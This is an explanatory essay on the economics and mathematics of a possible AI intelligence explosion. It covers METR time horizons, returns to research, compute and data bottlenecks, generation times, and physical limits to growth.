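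METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how an AI agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR measures the agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the task length, in hours of human work, at which that chance is 50 per cent. The agent itself usually works several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

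Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026). Within a month a new model had reached roughly 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 each doubling had taken a little over six months.

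The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and METR had to estimate how long most of the longer tasks in its new set would take people, because no one had done them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of the update, warn that such capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 40 hours could then be 17 or 92. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, and at the current pace a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

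A more serious doubt is whether such tasks resemble real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score the answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on the research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give their own AI agents. He calculated that the agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tasks would give figures 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

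Requiring 80 per cent success also shortens the horizon considerably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their horizon at about 50 per cent success is hours rather than minutes. A 33-fold gap would equal only a year and a half of progress if the horizon for real work doubled every 3.6 months, but Naam finds that it grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October.

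AI models are weakest at work that takes judgement and cannot be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and coding but difficult where success is hard to define (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*).

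The gap may be closing. METR rated some of the models' recent test designs "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model's designs were clearly below it. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. This weakness could matter for an intelligence explosion, because choosing which experiment to run next also takes judgement.

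### How the measure changes the curve

Whether AI progress looks linear, exponential or hyperbolic depends partly on the units. Chess ratings, for example, rise in a straight line while the odds of winning rise exponentially. A program that gains 50 Elo points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, each year. Ord points out that neither description is obviously the natural one.

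Time horizons raise a similar question about whether each doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people thirty minutes were almost as easy for AI as tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it does not explain the growth of 2026, because the best models had already passed thirty minutes.

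A logarithmic scale can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, but it cannot remove a finite-time singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. A scale with a maximum can remove the singularity. For example, suppose an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant average rate during a task, and developers reduce this rate by the same amount every year. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is then ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the rate, so the horizon grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

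| Year | Fatal mistakes per 100 hours of human work | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.7 hours |
| 1 | 6 | 11.6 hours |
| 2 | 4 | 17.3 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 34.7 hours |
| 4 | 0 | infinite |

The horizon grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity in year 4, although nothing has happened except a steady fall in mistakes to zero. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations had a singularity. Physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removes it.

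Real agents don't make mistakes at a constant rate. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant rate of mistakes would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. So to reach an infinite time horizon, developers would have to give a model abilities it lacks as well as make it more reliable at tasks it can already do.

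For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbola. The shorter doubling time since then could be the beginning of a hyperbola, but the table shows how a hyperbola can arise without a runaway increase in intelligence. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of any length of the kinds in the test. It might still be unable to learn from a few examples or have an original idea. Ord also points out that the horizon measures how long a task is, not how fast anyone can build the next system.

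## Whether returns to AI research are high enough

Good's explosion requires each machine to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Economists have turned this requirement into a condition that data can test. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and the constant δ sets the scale. In AI research, A usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power. "Software" covers everything except the hardware, including a model's design, training method and training data.

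The exponent λ measures how far extra research effort raises the speed of progress. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed by 2^λ. Progress becomes twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 41 per cent faster if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

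(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. To keep growth steady, a company needs 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers after each doubling, which equals 2^(1/r), where r = λ/β is the returns to research. It needs four times as many if r is 0.5, twice as many if r is 1, and 41 per cent more if r is 2.

AI researchers run on chips. With computing power C, a company can run CA of them (in suitable units), so doubling software efficiency doubles their number without any new hardware. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

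dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this has the form dA/dt = kA^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β or, equivalently, when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of researchers, which is more than steady growth requires.

The falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured shows that β is positive, but an explosion is still possible if β is smaller than λ. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress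 keeps slowing. If they require 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and if the pattern continues, the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings follow. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second.

### A worked example

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, applies this formula to AI research. It uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. This makes r about 1.39. The growth exponent is also 1.39, though the two match only because β is so close to 1.

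They take the starting speed from an estimate that better software currently doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. That is a continuous growth rate g of (ln 2)/4.5, or 0.154 a month, so the formula reaches infinity at

t* = 1/((p − 1)g) = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months

The table compares this with two lower values of λ, keeping β and the starting speed the same.

| | λ = 1.40 | λ = 1.01 | λ = 0.80 |
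|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.39 | 1 | 0.79 |
| First doubling | 3.9 months | 4.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Second doubling | 3.0 months | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
| Third doubling | 2.3 months | 4.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 10 or 11 days | 4.5 months | 18 months |

With a λ of 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency takes 16 per cent longer than the one before. Software would still become about 1,900 times more efficient in ten years, so even slowing progress could change a great deal. If growth stayed at its starting rate, software would become about 100 million times more efficient over the same period.

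These figures illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. Chan and colleagues regard infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down, and instead calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today's by the end of about 17 months. Over those months the loop would go through about nine doublings, which would take a little over three years at today's pace.

Their calculation assumes that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months. Li and colleagues point out that the formula then reaches infinity after 19 months instead of 16.7. The tenfold speed-up therefore comes less than two months before the formula fails, which is a good reason not to rely on the date predicted for it.

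The time until the formula reaches infinity is also proportional to the starting doubling time. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems. They divide the chips' daily capacity of roughly 10^13 tokens by the 500,000 or so that an AI system produces on a day's research task. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, but the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so full automation might speed up progress at once. Forethought guesses that the doubling time could fall to a month or two. If it fell to one month, the formula would reach infinity in less than four months.

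A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and that a thousandfold increase makes it almost 16,000 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. The value of r determines whether growth is explosive, but the date also depends on λ. If r were still 1.39, the formula would reach infinity in 23 months with a λ of 1, and in almost four years with a λ of 0.5.

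If λ exceeds β by only 0.01, the date is much later, 54 years away. Li and colleagues prove that if the difference could be any small positive number, the average waiting time is infinite, even though an explosion is certain eventually.

### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has to wait for AI to automate research before measuring r, because the same equation describes human researchers. When software improves at a steady rate, the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Therefore

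r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. To measure progress in software, researchers compare how much computing power older and newer methods need to reach the same score. One study of 231 language models found that the computing power needed for training halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Researchers usually estimate research effort from the number of papers or authors in a field.

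Forethought collected estimates of this kind from Epoch AI. Epoch AI later published new estimates in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues took their averages from those newer estimates.

| Field | Reported by | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Forethought | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
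| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Learning games from less data | Forethought | 1.6 | not given |
| Computer chess | Forethought | 0.8 | not given |
| Linear programming | Forethought | 1.1 | not given |
| Solving logic puzzles (satisfiability) | Forethought | 3.5 | not given |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is moderately good evidence that an explosion is possible. But only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and the estimates are not independent, because one organisation produced them using similar methods.

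The counts of research effort are also poor. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language processing to measure the effort behind language models. But the transformer, the design most of these models use, relies on a technique called residual connections, which owes a lot to research on image recognition. Leaving out such contributions makes the estimate of r too low if the omitted fields grew more slowly than the ones counted, and too high if they grew faster.

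Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff and spending since late 2022. In continuous annual rates, spending on computing power grew by 1.3, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1 (about threefold a year). They guessed that two-thirds of research money goes on computing power. Weighting the two inputs by their shares gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

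This is about half their estimate from counting papers, and it falls just below the threshold. The second method has a similar fault to the first, because it leaves out university research that OpenAI's staff build on. Effort has probably grown more slowly in universities, so including their work would raise r.

Computing power also grew enormously while researchers were improving the software. Some inventions, including the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured progress may depend on growing hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study that retrained older models with and without particular inventions. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9 per cent a year, did not depend on scale. If only this part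 counted, r would be about 0.1, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

That figure is probably much too low for this purpose. An invention that helps only in large training runs is still useful to a company that already has the hardware for them. But the study shows that past progress in software may be a poor guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips.

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because there is a limit to how efficient software can be. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, includes such a limit and bases many of its inputs on their judgement. It estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. Davidson and Houlden describe their view as falling between doubt that there will be any explosion and the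 expectation of an extremely rapid and lasting one.

### More researchers or better ones

In Jones's equation, many poor researchers can substitute for a good one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Running more copies of a mediocre AI system might not help with the hardest work either.

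Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI work on those tasks a unit of computing power provides. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough:

- If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people hold up the whole process.
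- If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, so the total stops growing.

Each kind of progress has its own r, and both values must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates to get growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07.

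Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate the longest tasks AI can do, and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate how much work takes longer than that. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributed 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to more computing power.

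To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent range | Share of runs above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 per cent |
| Both together | | | 49 per cent |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Comparing the two kinds of progress is more informative. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of runs, so it is the more likely obstacle. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

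This also limits what recent benchmark results can show. Time horizons have grown faster in 2026 than Tadepalli assumed, but this faster growth raises the returns for capability, which already looked high enough. Evidence that companies can run the same quality of AI researcher on fewer and fewer chips would matter more.

The model is too pessimistic about the effects of AI becoming much better than any person at choosing what to investigate, because it treats this only as greater efficiency at that task. The model also assumes that some research always needs people, so it does not describe what would happen after full automation.

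### Whether experiments need more computing power

AI researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas. Testing a new training method usually means training a model with it. If the hardware is fixed, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. This is the main objection to an explosion driven by software alone, and the models above leave it out.

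The answer depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Researchers might need fewer experiments if they designed them more carefully or were better at guessing which ideas would work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company responds by using σ per cent more computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both inputs into a version of Jones's equation and derived the condition for an explosion with fixed hardware:

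| How well researchers can replace experiments | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Well (σ above 1) | r is above 1 |
| Moderately (σ equals 1) | r × (1 − γ) is above 1 |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β is negative |

Here γ is computing power's share of research spending. If it is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, the middle condition requires r to be above 3, and none of their central estimates of r is that high.

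The last condition is even stricter, because a negative β means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

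But the largest models also grew, so each experiment at close to full size needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

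The same observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and both estimates have serious faults. Taking account of the size of the largest models changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. The second estimate relies on even weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

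One reply to the objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought points out that this has happened before. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, total research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition is again that r must be above 1. This is a good reply if useful experiments stay the same size. But companies also use efficient software to train more capable models. If researchers have to test new ideas on models close to the most capable ones, experiments grow as fast as efficiency does, and the fixed hardware can't run more of them.

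Researchers may also be able to learn from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. This would speed up progress once, but it would not change the condition for an explosion unless researchers kept finding ways to use even smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation is plausible, since researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs. They call the evidence on the whole question mixed.

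Even if experiments do prevent an explosion, progress could first become much faster. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a research note from Forethought, considers a σ of about 0.83. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the number of researchers, both starting at 1 and equally important. Total research effort is then

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ = −0.2

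As L goes to infinity, L^ρ falls to zero, because ρ is negative. With K still at 1, F approaches (½)^(−5), or 32, so an unlimited supply of researchers would speed up progress about thirtyfold. With a σ of 0.67 the limit is only fourfold, and with a σ of 0.5 it is twofold. Experiments are a bottleneck in all three cases, so we can't infer much about the size of the speed-up from that objection until someone measures σ properly.

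Ho and Whitfill think experiments on research itself would settle more than more statistical analysis would. For example, a company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. It could also check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough chips for that.

Data may be another bottleneck. According to Chan and colleagues, after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Developers increasingly have models generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from those that succeed. This should work for much of AI research, where a computer can run a proposed change and measure the result. It is less promising in biology, where feedback often requires laboratory work.

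### Feedback through the rest of the economy

All the conditions so far assume fixed hardware, but AI could also help to design chips, and profits from AI could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models an economy with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

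A simplified example with two sectors shows why the combination matters. Suppose the number of AI researchers is software efficiency multiplied by computing power. If doubling research effort doubles software efficiency r₁ times and computing power r₂ times, it doubles the number of researchers r₁ + r₂ times. Growth is therefore explosive when

r₁ + r₂ > 1

With returns of 0.6 in each sector, progress would slow down in either loop alone, but the two loops together would produce an explosion. An estimate of r below 1 for software is therefore much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion in general than against one driven by software alone.

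Returns in chip research may be high. Figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that the number of transistors per chip doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. But that effort included laboratories and machinery, which AI systems working as researchers could not have supplied.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

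The 5 per cent assumption is modest, but the six-year figure depends on fully automating software research, which is a much stronger assumption. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest. The simulation is better evidence that several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one than for any particular date.

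Chips also take far longer to improve than software, and Jones's equation leaves out such delays. Li and colleagues prove that adding any fixed delay to the feedback in their version of the model keeps A finite at every date, however high r is.

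## Whether each round of improvement can keep getting shorter

The equation dA/dt = kA^p assumes that feedback is instant, so that research speeds up the moment A rises. Real feedback comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train, test and deploy a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cover the distance, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough that an equation with instant feedback describes the howl well enough, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

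### What a finite-time singularity requires

Suppose every round takes a year and adds A² to A, which is the step-by-step version of hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after five years it is more than three million. With instant feedback, it would have reached infinity after one year. Growth in yearly rounds is still faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date. It would stay finite even if each round added more, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

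A process can reach infinity at a finite date only if it completes infinitely many rounds before that date. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total time stays finite. The table compares two series in which the first round takes one year and the second takes six months.

| Rounds completed | Time taken if rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … years | Time taken if rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years |
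|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 | just under 2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 | just under 2 years | 7.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 years | 14.4 years |

If the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years. If the nth round instead takes 1/n of a year, the total has no upper limit. The third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, and so do the fifth to eighth, the ninth to sixteenth, and so on. Even though the millionth round lasts only about 32 seconds, the process can't complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time.

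Ord proves that a finite-time singularity occurs exactly when both the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and ability grows without limit. The gain per round matters little, since adding one unit of ability each round is enough if the rounds shrink fast enough.

In two of his examples, the process without a singularity would be more dramatic to live through than the one with a singularity. In the one without, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years, but it never reaches infinity. In the other, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A does reach infinity, but this takes about a century, and A rises by only about ten in the first ten years.

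Generation time, the length of each round, is easy to confuse with doubling time. If yearly rounds multiply A by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, its doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. But every round still takes a year, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. Shrinking doubling times, like the recent ones for METR's time horizons, can therefore indicate super-exponential growth without indicating a singularity. In Yudkowsky's calculation, growth reaches infinity after four years because faster researchers halve the length of each successive round.

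If estimated returns to research (r) are above 1, that is decent evidence that growth will speed up while conditions stay as they are, but it can't show how short the rounds of improvement will eventually become. The conditions for a singularity concern the whole future of the process, and a company can measure only a few years of it.

### Growth with a fixed delay

Li and colleagues prove that a fixed delay keeps A finite. In their version of Jones's equation, better software adds to the research workforce only after a delay for training and deployment, say three months. All the AI researchers at work during any three-month period therefore run on software that existed before the period began. This workforce is finite, so it makes finite progress in that period, and the same is true of every period that follows.

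Growth can still be enormous. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r during each delay in the long run. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times more efficient would be a million times more efficient after one such doubling and a trillion times after two. Kurzweil expected this kind of double-exponential growth for other reasons.

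Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached the same limit by tracing the effects of one small improvement. He compared how much the improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress has become, a ratio that equals r in Jones's equation. If the ratio is above 1, the effect of the improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Extra chips and researchers can speed up the work within a cycle, but the effect cannot multiply by more than this ratio per cycle. With a ratio of 1.39 and a six-month cycle, the effect takes at least a year to double.

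Both results depend on a delay that nobody can shorten or bypass. If some improvements reached the AI researchers immediately, the proof by Li and colleagues would not apply. How far developers can shorten each round therefore matters in practice.

### How long the rounds are

The length of a round depends on what it changes. Ord's examples range from decades to seconds: developing a successor to the ultraviolet light process that prints today's most advanced chips takes decades, while changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, takes seconds.

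| What a round changes | Typical length |
|---|---|
| The method of making chips | decades |
| The number of chip factories | years |
| Pretraining, in which a new model learns from a huge collection of text and other data | months |
| Later training, which adjusts an existing model | days to months |
| The scaffold around a model | seconds or longer |

The shortest rounds also offer the least room for improvement. A model can rewrite its own scaffold many times in an hour, but if the model itself stays the same, the gains will probably run out quickly. To go further, developers need a better model, and eventually better chips, so the slower rounds start to limit the pace of improvement.

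Pretraining is the main delay in the software loop. Training a leading model took about three months in March 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). But if software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in about half the time.

The note's central estimate is that software efficiency must double five times before software research goes twice as fast. A company must use one more doubling to make training twice as fast too. The whole cycle becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly.

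Retraining causes a longer delay if AI takes over the research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In a simple simulation that starts with 100-day training runs, the modeled level of software becomes infinite after about 16 months, compared with five months without retraining. If the runs start at 30 days, it takes ten months.

This is a good reply to the claim that three-month training runs make an explosion impossible, but it does not show that generation times can approach zero. Ten halvings would shorten a 100-day training run to less than two and a half hours, and by then testing the new model would probably take longer than training it. The calculation also assumes that a company can always divide the work among its chips efficiently enough to finish sooner. Ord expects every kind of round to have some minimum length.

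### Speeding up, then levelling off

If rounds do have a minimum length, an intelligence explosion might go through three phases. At first, AI systems would take over more of the research and each round would get shorter, so growth would be super-exponential. Ord thinks that once rounds reach that minimum, each could plausibly keep improving ability by the same proportion. Growth would then be exponential again, but much faster than when people did the research. Finally, the improvements would start to run out and growth would level off.

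For example, suppose that each round doubles ability. The first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but never less than one month. Without that limit, ability would become infinite after 24 months. With it, ability after 24 months is 32 times its starting level. It then doubles every month, and a year later it is about 131,000 times its starting level. If ability had a ceiling of a trillion times its starting level, growth would have to slow before the end of the fifth year.

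Growth in the middle phase would instead become linear if each round added a fixed amount of ability rather than a fixed proportion. If the proportion kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential even with rounds of constant length.

A simple equation for the last two phases is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the ceiling. This gives an S-curve. When A reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and at K growth stops.

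Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect something similar in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They point out that rapid growth in natural systems usually meets obstacles that bend it into an S-curve long before any singularity, and that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research. Growth may also level off more than once. In Burtsev's model, progress stops reinforcing itself as one approach to AI runs out of improvements, but a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and restart the process.

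### How high the ceilings are

Several limits could stop the growth, and they are probably at very different heights. Ord lists these:

- Training data may not contain what a system needs to learn, especially about skills that people find hard to put into words.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of algorithm.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
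- Energy and matter are limited. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and reaching others would take a very long time.
- Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that heavily favoured its opponent, and it could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

An explosion could also stall before any of these limits, because of some weakness in the system that started it.

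Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates how much further effective computing power, a measure that counts better software as extra hardware, can grow.

| Source of growth | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | about a trillionfold |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 200-fold |
| Chips close to the physical limit | about 3 million-fold (including the 200-fold) |
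| More chips, powered by sunlight that reaches the Earth | about 300,000-fold |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's output | a further billionfold |

The figure for chips close to the physical limit comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10^20 erasures. If a calculation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, one joule could power 3 × 10^19 calculations, compared with about 10^13 on 2025 chips. Computers that never erased information could in principle do more calculations per joule.

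The software figure is much less certain. Forethought estimated that a person learns everything they know with about 10^24 calculations, and guessed that training GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10^29. If a calculation in a computer can be as useful as one in a brain, training could become at least 100,000 times more efficient. Training could probably become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and, as Chalmers argued, evolution is unlikely to have found the best design. Allowing for this adds another four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of nine to fifteen. The trillionfold figure is the midpoint of that range.

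A trillionfold increase in effective computing power does not mean a trillionfold increase in intelligence. On the same figures, GPT-6 would need about 5,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, an increase Forethought treated as similar to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A trillionfold increase is a little more than three successive 5,000-fold increases. If each brought a similar improvement, the resulting systems would be far more capable than today's, but they might not be beyond comparison with them.

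Data may be the first limit developers reach. They have improved training data largely by drawing on human skill, for instance by hiring experts to demonstrate tasks step by step. Once AI systems surpass those experts, they will have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this would slow every round by about the same proportion. Rounds of eight, four and two months might become 12, six and three, but each would still be shorter than the last.

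That reasoning holds if the handicap is constant, but the rounds could stop getting shorter if good data becomes harder to create with each step above human level. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, expects data to be a problem even earlier. He told Transformer for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that systems need data to master AI research in the first place. Forethought partly agrees, since it also thinks data could plausibly run short before AI has automated AI research.

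Growth could therefore stop far below the limits of intelligence and still far exceed human ability. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and learn within one lifetime, and none of these restrictions applies to a data centre. A system far above human level would not have to be all-powerful, and Genewein and colleagues warn against taking for granted that superintelligence could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will.

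### How early anyone could tell

Li and colleagues also calculated how long an observer would need to distinguish the start of an explosion from steady exponential growth. In this model, which has no delay, improvements arrive at random times and each one raises software efficiency by the same percentage. The observer sees every improvement and knows both how often they arrived at the start and exactly how quickly they would speed up in an explosion. The observer must decide which kind of growth is under way, with at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in either case.

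The results below use the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months. They illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the observer can tell | Software efficiency by then | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6 times the start | 10.1 months |
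| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 17 times | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 512 times | 1.7 months |
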